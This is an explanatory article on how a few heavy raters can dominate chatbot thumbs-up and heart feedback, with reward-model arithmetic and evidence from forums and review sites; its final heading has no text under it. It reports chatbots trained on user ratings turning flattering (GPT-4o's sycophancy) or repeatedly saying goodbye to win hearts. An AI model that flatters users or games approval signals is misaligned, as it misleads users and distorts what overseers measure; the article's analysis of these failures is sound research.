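# Participation inequality and heavy users in chatbot feedback

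## How a rating in a chat window becomes a training signal, and why frequent raters count for more

Participation inequality is the pattern in which a small share of users produces a large share of all contributions. In online communities, for example, a few members often write most of the posts. Product reviews are distorted in a related way, because people with very good or very bad experiences write more than their share. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers, and the companies behind them may use the clicks to train later models. If most clicks come from a small group, that group's tastes could shape the answers everybody gets.

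How far this happens in the large commercial products is hard to establish because, as far as outsiders can tell, no provider has published how its ratings are divided among its users. How a click affects a model is much better understood, and some arithmetic shows when a few people can sway the model.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement the user chooses to give. Engineers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as whether the user accepts a suggestion. Heavy users send many more messages than the typical user, while frequent raters give many more ratings than the typical rater. One person may be both, but a heavy user can also never rate a response.

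### From the button to the model

The chat service first records the rating. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for trying out Gemini models, Google logs the prompts and answers of the rated conversation, any uploaded files, the rating, any category or comment the user adds, and technical details such as the model and its settings.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of how chat ratings can become a training signal. It describes how a team at Meta trained a version of the company's Llama model on heart emojis, which users of the Meta AI chatbot leave by pressing and holding on an answer. The team also considered thumbs but chose the heart, partly because it correlated most strongly with people still using the chatbot in their second week. The paper classes hearts as implicit feedback,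 though leaving one is a deliberate judgment of the answer, just as a thumb is. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none, but nothing to identify the user.

The team used a million such examples to train a reward model, which is a model that learns from human judgements to score answers. This one estimates the probability that an answer in a given conversation will get a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, so the researchers oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of the examples.

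The scores change the chatbot in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The chatbot model writes several candidate answers to a prompt (four in this case), the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Two other reward models, fitted to the judgements of expert annotators, also scored helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). The team gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and compared the three resulting chatbots on live users.

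Hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and by 28% at the highest, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The chatbot also began saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. After training, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who showed no sign of leaving. Reactions to one message in a thousand changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone in the test, including people who never react.

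### A thumb is a label without a partner

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it does not show how a different answer to the same prompt would have been rated. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the more common practice of training on rankings, in which a person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. ChatGPT has collected both kinds of feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) document in *Constraining Participation* that in May 2023 ChatGPT's interface had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and also asked users who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same.

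The difference matters because raters differ in generosity. The standard reward model for pairs gives answer A a score a and answer B a score b, and sets the probability that a person prefers A at

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Only the gap between a and b affects this number, so a rater's generosity cancels out if it adds the same amount to every answer's score. A thumbs rating covers a single answer, so the bias remains. Someone who approves nine answers in ten raises the scores of the answers they happen to see, and someone who clicks only when annoyed lowers the scores of theirs.

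Some of this effect cancels out during reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same prompt, because a bonus tied to the prompt raises all their scores equally. The part tied to the kind of answer remains. If generous raters write warmly and so tend to get warm replies, a reward model will score warm replies higher partly because those raters are generous. Some methods are built for unpaired labels (Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on single good-or-bad labels), but they use the same clicks.

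Users decide when to give a thumbs rating, whereas Google controls how often each person is asked for a comparison in AI Studio, where it occasionally shows two responses side by side and asks the user to choose. Pairing does not by itself even out how much each person contributes, because someone who answers 200 comparisons still supplies a hundred times as many as someone who answers two.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google state

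Of the three companies, OpenAI has been the most explicit that thumbs ratings reach its models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in spring 2025 after an update had made ChatGPT noticeably flattering, OpenAI wrote that it teaches its models with user signals such as thumbs ratings. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the update had introduced a new reward signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs data. It also explained that several reward signals, each with its own weight, score the model's responses during reinforcement learning, and that the mix determines the resulting behaviour. The weight of the thumbs signal is not public.

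OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings when it decides whether to release a model. Before a launch it runs A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users, and looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in aggregate. So if frequent raters like a certain style, their clicks can first train a model towards that style and then help it pass the test. Training on user feedback is not new. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback on factually wrong answers, together with labelled comparisons, to train the reward models that reduced GPT-4's fabrications.

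As of August 2026, ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. But under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks a thumb to rate a response, the entire conversation may be used for training. Among users who have opted out, frequent raters can therefore contribute more text as well as more labels. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

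According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user on a consumer plan rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train models. The commercial edition of the same article states that Anthropic does not train on customers' chats by default, except when they give explicit feedback, and that the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation. When a Gemini user who has turned off activity-saving sends feedback, Google collects it along with context that includes the last 24 hours of that user's chats, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying questions and answers. Trained teams review the material, and Google uses it to improve its services and machine-learning technologies.

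Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether ratings feed a reward model, or how much they count if they do. Anthropic says it separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google says it keeps reviewed feedback apart from the user's account. These steps protect privacy, but they could also make it impossible to tell later that 200 ratings came from one person, unless the company replaces the ID with a pseudonym or counts each user's ratings beforehand. Neither company has said whether it does either of these.

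### Who uses the product, who clicks, and when

A rating passes through three filters before it reaches the training set, and any one of them can bias the result even if the other two do not.

Only people who use a chat product can rate its answers. In the product's first months, these are mostly early adopters, whose needs may not be typical. Even in a mature product, the mix of users varies by purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professions. Some of these people are left out of the training data, however, because chatbot companies often exclude employers' business accounts by default.

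Most conversations receive no rating. Feedback rates are low wherever researchers have reported them, though studies measure them over different units. For Cider Chat, a Google assistant for programmers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports ratings on 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations, or about 200 rated turns in about 120 conversations. That is about 1.7 ratings per rated conversation, which hints that ratings cluster, though longer conversations would produce some clustering anyway. For Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives a rate below 2% of reports and notes that thumbs come only from self-selecting users. The researchers preferred to measure success by clicks on links, which occurred on at least 15% of the same tool's reports. None of these figures is a share of users. A rate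 of 2% of conversations could equally mean that every user rates one conversation in fifty or that one user in fifty rates all of theirs.

A change in who gives feedback can also look like a change in the model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine the cause, but one possible explanation was a shift in the kind of people giving feedback.

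Raters also differ in how often they click and what prompts them to. Meta's hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, while Asta's users and Google's programmers presumably click for other reasons. What prompts a click can skew the ratings even if everyone rates equally often overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that people like half of all answers, and rate 2% of the answers they like and 1% of those they dislike. Two thirds of the ratings would then be positive, although people liked only half the answers. If people are most likely to rate very good and very bad experiences, those experiences will be over-represented in the ratings, which is called extremity bias.

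### The click-weighted average

Suppose now that everybody clicks honestly and that the only inequality is in how much they click. Take one kind of answer, say a flattering reply to a user's business idea. User i rates it nᵢ times and approves in a share pᵢ of those cases. The reward model never sees who clicked, so it has to settle on one approval probability, r, for all of them. Training pushes r to the value that minimises the usual penalty for wrong predictions (the cross-entropy loss, which Meta's team also used), summed over every label:

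− Σ nᵢ [ pᵢ log r + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − r) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

This is an average of the users' approval rates in which user i has weight nᵢ / Σ nᵢ, so someone who clicks 200 times counts a hundred times as much as someone who clicks twice. No step in the procedure is faulty. The model has correctly estimated how the next click will go, which is a different quantity from the average approval rate when each person counts equally.

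This result assumes that the reward model has enough data and flexibility to reach the minimum, and that nothing in the conversation reveals who is writing. Real conversations do reveal something about the writer. A model that reads ten turns of chat can distinguish a programmer from somebody who wants company, and it can learn separate scores for the two. The averaging then happens within each kind of conversation, and frequent raters have the most weight in the topics they favour. Labels like Meta's also change the weights. They count an answer without a heart as a 0, so every message is a label and nᵢ is the number of messages. Heavy users therefore carry weight whether or not they react, although all the 1s come from people who do.

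Unequal clicking also makes an average less reliable, and a single number captures by how much. If people's opinions vary with variance σ², the weighted average above has variance σ² × Σnᵢ² / (Σnᵢ)². An ordinary average over N people with one vote each has variance σ² / N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the effective number of raters:

(Σ nᵢ)² / Σ nᵢ².

The effective number of raters equals the actual number when everyone clicks equally often and falls to 1 when one person makes every click. Survey statisticians use the same formula for weighted samples.

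Han and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their live test as though each of the million prompts per chatbot were an independent draw. They report that the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts and the middle version about 1,097, a significant difference (p = 0.034). If some users leave many hearts each, the true variance is larger than they calculated, and an increase of about 17% would be enough to raise that p-value above 0.05. The result for the most heavily optimised version, which earned about 1,280 hearts, would remain significant even if the variance were nearly nine times as large.

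### An invented example

In this made-up example, a chat product has 10,000 raters. The 100 frequent raters click 200 times each, and the other 9,900 click twice each. Every rater divides their clicks between two styles of answer, one flattering and one plain, in the same proportion.

| | 100 frequent raters | 9,900 other raters | All clicks pooled | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20,000 | 19,800 | 39,800 | |
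| Share of clicks | 50.3% | 49.7% | 100% | |
| Approve the flattering answer | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Approve the plain answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 100 people give 200 ratings each and 9,900 people give two each, the most active 1 per cent of raters supply just over half of the ratings. The effective number of raters is 39,800² / (100 × 200² + 9,900 × 2²), or about 392. The average rating is therefore only as precise as one from 392 equally active people, and its margin of error is about five times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 people were equally active.

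The flattering answer leads 60 to 50 when every click is counted, but trails 40 to 50 when counted by person. A reward model fitted to the clicks will score it higher. Reinforcement learning then tends to widen the gap, because it does not produce flattering answers in proportion to the votes. A procedure that keeps the best-scoring of several candidates, as Meta's did, picks the flattering one whenever it scores higher, so a ten-point lead in clicks can make flattery the chatbot's usual manner towards everyone. If the product had a million users, that would include 990,000 who never rated anything.

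The result reversed because the frequent raters liked flattery more than the others did, not because the effective number of raters was low. The pooled figure differs from the average over people by the covariance between nᵢ and pᵢ, divided by the mean of nᵢ. If the 100 frequent raters had liked flattery as much as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and the pooled figure would have come out at 40%, noisier but not biased. With the other raters at 40%, the flattering answer draws level with the plain one when the frequent raters' approval rate reaches about 60%, and it wins above that. A count of clicks per user, if a provider published one, would therefore show how much weight the frequent raters have but not whether that weight changes the model. That also depends on how their opinions differ from other people's, as does whether a per-user cap, a limit on how many ratings from one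 user enter the training data, would change anything.

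## Online communities: how few members do most of the contributing

In the invented example, 1% of raters supplied half of the clicks. Researchers have counted more lopsided splits in real online communities. Will Hill studied the pattern in the early 1990s at Bell Communications Research, an American telephone-industry laboratory, and his colleague Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, later made it famous. *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality in Social Media and Online Communities* (Nielsen, 2006) divides a community's members into 90% who read but do not contribute (lurkers), 9% who contribute from time to time, and 1% who account for most of the content.

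Nielsen offered this as a rule of thumb that participation "more or less" follows. He also described the underlying pattern as a Zipf curve. If members are ranked from most to least active, plotting activity against rank on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. A Zipf curve does not always produce a 90-9-1 split, because the shares depend on the slope of the line and the size of the community. If activity were exactly inversely proportional to rank, the second member would write half as much as the first, and the third a third as much. In a community of 10,000, the top 1% would then write about 53% of the content, and the next 9% and the bottom 90% would each write just under a quarter. The curve must be steeper in a community whose bottom 90% write next to nothing.

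The 2006 article, which also circulated under the headline *Participation Inequality*, was imprecise about how much the top 1% contribute. Its summary credited them with "almost all the action", but its list of the three groups credited them only with "most contributions". In *UX Roundup* (2024), Nielsen put their share at about 90%. The 2006 article also warned companies that customer feedback tends to come from the same 1%.

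### Counting posts, and counting people

Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, tested the 1% rule on support sites for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and smoking. He worked for the company that ran the sites and had their complete databases, which covered between 4 and 11 years. After removing posts by paid moderators, he ranked each site's registered members, 63,990 in total, by how much they had posted. He then divided each ranking into the top 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%.

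| Group | Members | Posts | Share of posts | Posts per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 641 | 425,415 | 73.6% | 664 |
| Next 9% | 5,759 | 143,066 | 24.7% | 25 |
| Remaining 90% | 57,590 | 9,868 | 1.7% | 0.2 |

Van Mierlo concluded that the rule held on all four sites, but he fixed the sizes of the groups in advance, so they could not test it. About 19.4% of members had posted at least once, which means that about 6,000 of the people he classed as lurkers had written something, usually only a post or two. The share of posts was not fixed, and it supports only the weakest of Nielsen's wordings, that the top 1% write most of the content, and not the stronger ones, that they write almost all of it or 90%. The pooled figure also depends heavily on the smoking site, which produced 89% of all the posts. On the other three sites together, the top 1% wrote about 62% of the posts.

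By contrast, the BBC reported in 2012 that 77% of British internet users took part online in some way. Much of the gap arises because van Mierlo counted posts on one kind of site, while the BBC asked about people's activity across the internet and included light forms of participation. Someone who reads a stop-smoking forum without posting but shares holiday photos with friends would be a lurker in van Mierlo's data and a participant in the BBC's.

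The choice of denominator matters as much. Anyone could read the four health sites without registering, and van Mierlo points out that his top 1% would be an even smaller fraction if he could have counted those readers. Nielsen, in *Don’t Design for Average Users*, counts all of Wikipedia's visitors and finds that 99.8% never contribute and about 1,000 people (0.003%) make two thirds of the edits. *Preliminary Evidence for the Emergence of a Health Care Online Community*, a study of a health-care hashtag on Twitter, counts only people who tweeted. Of its 49,459 users, more than half tweeted once, and the 5% who tweeted more than 20 times wrote 72% of the tweets. This is nearly the same concentration as on van Mierlo's sites, where the 641 most active members, the 1% who wrote 74% of the posts, were about 5% of the people who had ever posted.

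When a model is trained on ratings, the weight of the most active people depends on how ratings are distributed among those who rate. People who never rate don't affect the click-weighted average or the effective number of raters, but they matter in judging whether raters resemble everyone else.

Some sites are less unequal than these. Ochoa and Duval found that the top 10% of users wrote 50% of the reviews on Amazon and made 64% of the catalogues on LibraryThing, a site where people list their books, according to open2learn's blog post *Participation Inequality* (2008). On van Mierlo's sites, the top 10% wrote 98% of the posts.

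Such figures also change as people repeat them. In Pew Research Center data on 869 American adults who use TikTok, the most active 25% posted 98% of the public videos. Nielsen correctly calculated from this in 2024 that they posted 147 times as many videos per person as the other 75%. *Don’t Design for Average Users* gives the same 147 as the ratio between the top 1% of creators and light posters, but Pew's two-way split cannot isolate the top 1%.

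### Why a few people pile up so many votes

Post counts show that activity is unequal but not how it becomes so. In *Diversity of Online Community Activities*, Hogg and Szabo (2018) looked for a mechanism in data from Essembly, a political site whose members wrote short statements on controversial issues and voted on them. These votes are more like thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies than forum posts are. The data run from the site's launch in August 2005 to December 2006 and cover 15,424 users and 1.3 million votes, excluding ten statements that everyone saw while registering.

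The number of votes per user followed a long-tailed distribution, in which most people have small totals and a few have enormous ones. The number of users who cast v votes was roughly proportional to v to the power of −1.45, so a total ten times as large was about 28 times as rare. Hogg and Szabo explain this with two quantities for each user: how long the person stays active (T), and how many things the person does per day while active (ρ). Voting made up about 94% of all actions, the rest being new statements and links to other members, so that

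votes ≈ 0.94 × ρ × T.

Most users stayed for less than a day. Hogg and Szabo fitted their model to the 4,762 who stayed longer and who cast most of the votes. These users left as if each had the same small chance of quitting on any given day, and they stayed 124 days on average. Differences in length of stay alone would produce only moderate inequality, since a user who stays longer than 95% of the others stays about four times as long as the median user. Daily rates of activity varied much more, following a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median was about one action a day, but the busiest users pulled the mean above four. By the fitted curve, the user at the 95th percentile was about 16 times as active per day as the median user.

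Multiplying how often people vote by how long they stay gives total votes a longer tail than either quantity has alone. The two were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.06), so about one user in 400 would be in the top 5% on both, and would cast at least 70 times as many votes as a user at the median on both. If the fitted curves hold in the extremes, an average over all these users' votes would be only as precise as one from a thirty-sixth as many equally active users. Differences in how often people vote and how long they stay are enough to produce this inequality, without a rich-get-richer effect or anyone trying to dominate.

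Hogg and Szabo are cautious about the causes, since different processes can produce the same distribution and only experiments could tell them apart. Their model does not explain why people's rates differ, and it treats each rate as constant although individual users in the records speed up and slow down. The model still fits the data closely, and they expect it to apply to other sites where people choose how much to take part.

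If participation inequality does apply to chatbot ratings, the length of the collection period should matter. In a single week of ratings, people differ mainly in how often they click. Over two years, they also differ in how long they stay, and loyal users keep adding ratings after others have dropped out. Nielsen similarly observes that the gap in usage between heavy and median users tends to widen from daily to monthly counts, and widens further when newcomers are mixed with veterans. For AI tools at work, he reports that a user at the 95th percentile sends six times as many messages as the median user, and 17 times as many coding requests. These figures don't show how many of the messages anyone rated.

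Very active members were not noticeably better contributors either. Hogg and Szabo estimated how interesting each statement was from its votes, adjusting for its age, and found practically no relation between members' activity rates and the appeal of their statements (again a correlation of −0.06). Members who stayed longer wrote slightly more appealing statements (a correlation of 0.16). Van Mierlo advised managers of health forums to recruit and keep their most prolific members, which makes sense for a forum that needs new posts. A company using ratings to learn what its users want has less reason to recruit frequent raters, because the two-hundredth rating from one person mostly repeats information about that person.

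### Does clicking spread wider than writing?

Participation inequality would matter less for thumbs ratings if many more people clicked than wrote. Nielsen does not expect one-click feedback to increase participation much, even though a click takes a second and no skill. He lists an occasional "like" among the things that the middle 9% do.

Essembly gives some support to the optimistic view. About four in five registered users voted on at least one statement beyond the initial ten, whereas only one in five members of van Mierlo's health sites ever wrote a post. *Employing the Gini coefficient to measure participation inequality*, a later study that follows those sites to the end of 2015, reports that the share was still low, at 19.2% of 78,903 registrants. But Essembly was built for voting, and every newcomer practised it on the registration page. Essembly was also a political site, while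 the health sites were support groups for addiction and depression, where people have strong reasons to stay silent.

Quora, a question-and-answer site, would allow a fairer comparison, because the same members can both answer questions and vote on answers. Paul, Hong and Chi (2012), in *Who Is Authoritative?*, followed 3,917 of its users for 23 days in 2011. Of these, 71.4% had voted on at least one answer. They cast 49,327 votes in total, making voting their most common activity. The median was 7 votes and the mean 17.6. Both averages evidently cover voters only, because dividing the total by the mean gives about 2,800 people, which is the number who had voted. The mean for the whole sample is 12.6.

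These figures cannot settle the matter because Paul and colleagues built their sample from everyone who had answered a question in any of 60 topics. That is why 95.1% of the sample had written answers, a larger share than had voted. The sample left out Quora's silent readers, whom an easier form of participation might have drawn in. Even among people willing to write, more than a quarter did not vote at all during the study.

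Making it easy to vote does not even out how much each person votes. The mean among voters was two and a half times the median, which happens when a few people vote far more than the rest. Paul and colleagues describe the distribution as roughly a power law, like those of the other activities on the site. On Essembly, four fifths of users voted, but the 31% who stayed for more than a day cast most of the votes. A chat product could likewise persuade most of its users to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down once and still get most of its ratings from a small group.

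Thumbs may not reach even Quora's level of participation. Votes on Quora are public, and they move answers up the page and reward the people who wrote them. Several of the ten users whom Paul and colleagues interviewed were there partly to build a reputation. A thumb in a private chat has no audience, and the person clicking it has usually already got what they came for. The low feedback rates of Meta AI and Google's coding assistant fit this explanation, although they don't measure the share of users who give feedback.

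## Product and film ratings: extreme opinions, early buyers and frequent reviewers

Participation inequality concerns how many ratings each person gives, but people also choose which experiences to rate. Researchers have studied that choice most closely in product reviews, where star ratings are public and a few companies also know what customers who didn't leave a review thought.

### Why ratings pile up at both ends of the scale

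Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution*, analysed about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. In each category, between 72% and 78% of the ratings were four or five stars. A bar chart of the ratings is shaped roughly like a J, with some one-star ratings, few in the middle and many five-star ratings. Products that averaged three stars also had a peak at each end. Their average usually meant that some buyers loved the product and others hated it, rather than that most people found it ordinary.

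Collecting more reviews does not remove the J shape from the distribution of product ratings. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, found this shape in the ratings of individual products with more than 2,000 reviews each.

They blame two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy what they expect to like, so someone who would have given an album two stars seldom buys it (purchasing bias). Buyers with strong feelings are also more likely to write reviews than lukewarm ones (under-reporting bias, also called extremity bias).

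To see what ratings look like without self-selection, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a pop album, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked them all to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's, which 60 did.

| Ratings of *Mr. A-Z* | Amazon reviewers | Students asked to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.54 | 3.12 |
| Five stars | almost half | 3% |
| Two to four stars | under 40% | about 90% |
| One star | 17% | 7% |

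Because the students had not chosen the album, the comparison cannot show how much each of the two biases contributes. It also covers only one album and a small group. Students who felt more passionately about the album said they would be more willing to review it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62), which points to extremity bias in particular.

The two biases affect an average differently. Purchasing bias raises it, because the people who would have disliked the product are missing. Extremity bias can push it either way, depending on which end of the scale is more vocal. Hu and colleagues worked out when the two would cancel. In their model, people's valuations of a product form a bell curve around its true quality. A person buys if their valuation is above the price, p, and then writes a review only if the valuation is below a lower threshold, a, or above an upper one, b. If φ is the height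 of the bell curve at each point, the average review equals the true quality only when

φ(a) = φ(p) + φ(b).

Nothing in a market makes this equation hold, so the average of many thousands of reviews will normally converge to the wrong value. Something similar could happen with a chatbot, since people who dislike its manner can stop using it and so stop rating it.

### What changes when a company asks for ratings

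Hotels allow a better test than the album, because a hotel company can ask its guests privately what they thought and then see which of them write public reviews. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used such records from a group with more than 4,000 hotels. Members of its loyalty programme rated their stays from 1 to 10 in a private survey. The company then invited a random quarter of them to post a review on its website, while the others could post one without an invitation. The analysis covers 389,789 people who took the survey between January 2014 and May 2015.

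Among public reviews, the share that comes from guests with a private rating of s is

αₛ × pₛ / p̄,

where αₛ is the share of such guests among all guests, pₛ is their probability of posting a review, and p̄ is the average probability. If everybody is equally likely to post, the fraction equals 1 and the reviews mirror the guests' experiences. Under extremity bias, it is above 1 for the best and worst ratings and below 1 for those in between. The coefficients of Karaman's statistical model imply these probabilities:

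| Private rating of the stay | Posts a review unasked | Posts a review when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Among guests the company did not ask to post, the angriest were more than six times as likely to do so as those who had given their stay a 7. Among guests it did ask, they were only 1.6 times as likely. The invitation had its greatest effect on people with moderate opinions, so it reduced extremity bias without removing it. Karaman also measured how far the private ratings of guests who posted differed from those of all guests, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It fell from 0.078 without an invitation to 0.016 with one.

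Asking every guest for a rating corrected the spread of the ratings but not the average. In simulations of a typical hotel, guests' private ratings averaged 4.41 on a five-point scale, while the public ratings averaged 4.51 if the hotel asked everyone and 4.49 if it asked no one. The most satisfied guests were the largest group, and they were over-represented to a similar degree in both cases. A reward model fitted to thumbs ratings estimates an average approval rate, so reminding more chatbot users to click might bring in milder opinions and still leave the approval rate too high.

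The guests in Karaman's study were unusual because they had already answered the hotel group's survey email, which only about 2% of people do. The invitation to post a review came straight after the survey, and about half of those invited accepted. Karaman attributes this partly to people being more likely to agree to a larger request after agreeing to a small one. A chatbot that interrupts a conversation to ask for a rating will probably get a much lower response rate, and the people who do respond may again be those with strong feelings.

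The hotel study also found a bias in the opposite direction. Guests who posted unasked saw the hotel's average rating while writing, and many adjusted their own rating towards it. This conformity made the public ratings more representative by pulling extreme ratings towards the middle. People who rate a chatbot's answer in a private conversation see no average, so conformity cannot moderate their ratings.

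Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, tried reminders on yourXpert, a German platform for expert advice. One- and five-star ratings made up 90.4% of those left before any reminder, 83.5% of those left after a first reminder, and 79.9% of those left after a second reminder with an offer of €5. People who rated only after a reminder were slightly less extreme, and the share across all three groups was 86%.

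Collecting more representative ratings can still be worthwhile. In another test, Schoenmueller and colleagues asked 146 people to rate songs, whether or not they would have reviewed them. Across 39 songs, the average survey ratings explained about 17% of the variation in Amazon sales rank, while the average Amazon ratings explained 0.4%. The number of Amazon reviews was a better guide to sales than their average rating, so Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, advises shoppers to give more weight to how many reviews a product has than to its rating.

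### Frequent reviewers are less extreme

The same study offers the broadest evidence on how the number of reviews a person writes relates to how extreme those reviews are. Schoenmueller and colleagues collected more than 280 million reviews by 24 million people on 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp, IMDb and Airbnb. They measured polarity, the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale. On a five-star scale, polarity would be 40% if people used every rating equally often. More than two thirds of the platforms were above 40%. On others, such as the beer site RateBeer, the film site MovieLens and Netflix, the average was below 30%.

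Platforms whose reviewers each wrote more reviews tended to have fewer extreme ratings. The number of reviews per reviewer (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms. But platforms differ in many other ways, and 22 platforms are too few to rule out those differences as the cause. The researchers therefore compared how frequent and infrequent reviewers rated the same restaurants on Yelp, taking the quarter of reviewers who wrote the most reviews per month and the quarter who wrote the fewest. One-star and five-star ratings made up 36% of the frequent reviewers' ratings and 57% of the infrequent reviewers'. The infrequent reviewers were more extreme at about four fifths of the 36,882 restaurants.

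The researchers argue that frequent reviewers give less extreme ratings because they are less selective about what they review. Someone who reviews nearly every meal will include the ordinary ones, while someone who writes one review a year is likely to be prompted by a very good or very bad meal. A survey of 95 Yelp reviewers supports this, as those who reviewed more often also reviewed a larger share of the restaurants they visited. In two experiments with master's students, the researchers asked one group to review the last restaurant they had visited or book they had read, and another to review one they had chosen to review before or would be most likely to review. The second group's ratings were more extreme. Because the students were randomly assigned to groups, this is good evidence that choosing what to review makes ratings more extreme.

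Practice may also contribute. In *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* (2020), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues argue that experienced reviewers weigh more aspects of a service and so reach extreme verdicts less often. This would also produce the pattern on Yelp, and both explanations could be true.

If frequent reviewers are less extreme, their large share of the ratings reduces extremity bias. About 46% of a restaurant's ratings would be one or five stars if the two Yelp groups supplied equal numbers, compared with about 40% if the frequent reviewers supplied four fifths. The figures in *The polarity of online reviews* suggest that the two biases work in opposite directions here, although the researchers did not calculate how much one offsets the other.

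However, less extreme ratings are not necessarily more representative. On Yelp, frequent reviewers gave a larger proportion of positive ratings than infrequent reviewers did for 63% of restaurants, but platforms with more reviews per person had a less positive balance of ratings. A fuller account of one person's experiences also does not show what other people experienced.

A per-user cap on chatbot feedback would limit the influence of heavy users but could worsen selection bias. It would shift weight to occasional raters, who, if chatbot users resemble Yelp's, are the most selective about what they rate. Schoenmueller and colleagues suggest that rating sites do the opposite and give frequent reviewers more weight, based partly on a comparison of film ratings. Average ratings on IMDb, whose reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each, had a correlation of 0.79 with critics' scores,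 compared with 0.37 on Amazon, whose reviewers had written an average of four. Critics' scores are a sensible benchmark for finding good films, but they are less useful for learning what a chatbot's users want, since a frequent rater who likes flattery is no more correct than another user who dislikes it.

### Early buyers rate differently

Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, examined how early buyers of a product may have different preferences from later ones, and how people who read their reviews may not correct for the difference. The first readers of a new novel, for example, are often fans of its author. Their honest, enthusiastic reviews persuade other people to buy the book, and the average rating falls when some of these buyers are disappointed and say so.

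Data from Schoenmueller and colleagues fit this account. They looked at the first review of each of 2.3 million books on Amazon and 79,750 restaurants on Yelp, which no earlier review could have influenced. These first ratings were already extreme and mostly positive. As a restaurant's reviews accumulated, the share of five-star ratings fell and the share of one-star ratings rose, and books showed a similar pattern. The mix of customers may have changed, but later reviewers could also have been reacting to earlier reviews.

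A company that trains a chatbot on its first months of ratings runs the same risk, whatever its early adopters were like. The problem may be harder to notice than in a bookshop, where everyone can see the average rating fall. Users who don't share the early adopters' tastes may leave, or use the next version without rating anything.

### A harder procedure leaves more of the voting to a few

The amount of work a site requires also influences who rates. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased* (Kostakos, 2009) compared three sites. On IMDb, a registered user could rate a film with one click. Amazon also required a title and a written or video review. BookCrossing, whose members leave books in public places for strangers to find, required a written review and a code from a label on the physical copy. To rate a new book, its owner first had to register it, print the label and stick it on.

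| | Amazon (films) | BookCrossing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 379,651 | 1,149,780 |
| Voters who voted only once | 58% | 56% |
| Votes cast by each of the most active 5% | more than 7 | more than 30 |

One-time voters made up almost the same share of voters on both sites, but they cast a much smaller share of the votes on BookCrossing, where the most active people voted far more. The sample sizes in one of Kostakos's statistical tests imply that about 105,000 BookCrossing members had voted. If so, one-time voters would have cast about 5% of that site's votes, compared with about 21% on Amazon. Kostakos concluded that BookCrossing's elaborate procedure left most of the voting to a very small group.

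The evidence for that conclusion is thin. IMDb did not publish votes by user, so the comparison of voters leaves out the site with the easiest procedure. BookCrossing appeals to devoted readers, who might vote a lot under any procedure. Its data also include books that members logged but did not score, which are coded as 0 and outnumber the real ratings. Kostakos acknowledged that three sites are a small sample and that an ideal study would systematically vary the design of large communities and observe how voting changed.

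He also found that BookCrossing's most active members voted mostly for obscure titles, where they had the most influence because few others had voted. If the same is true of chatbots, a few users could largely determine the ratings for an unusual kind of request but have little effect on common ones.

### From stars to thumbs

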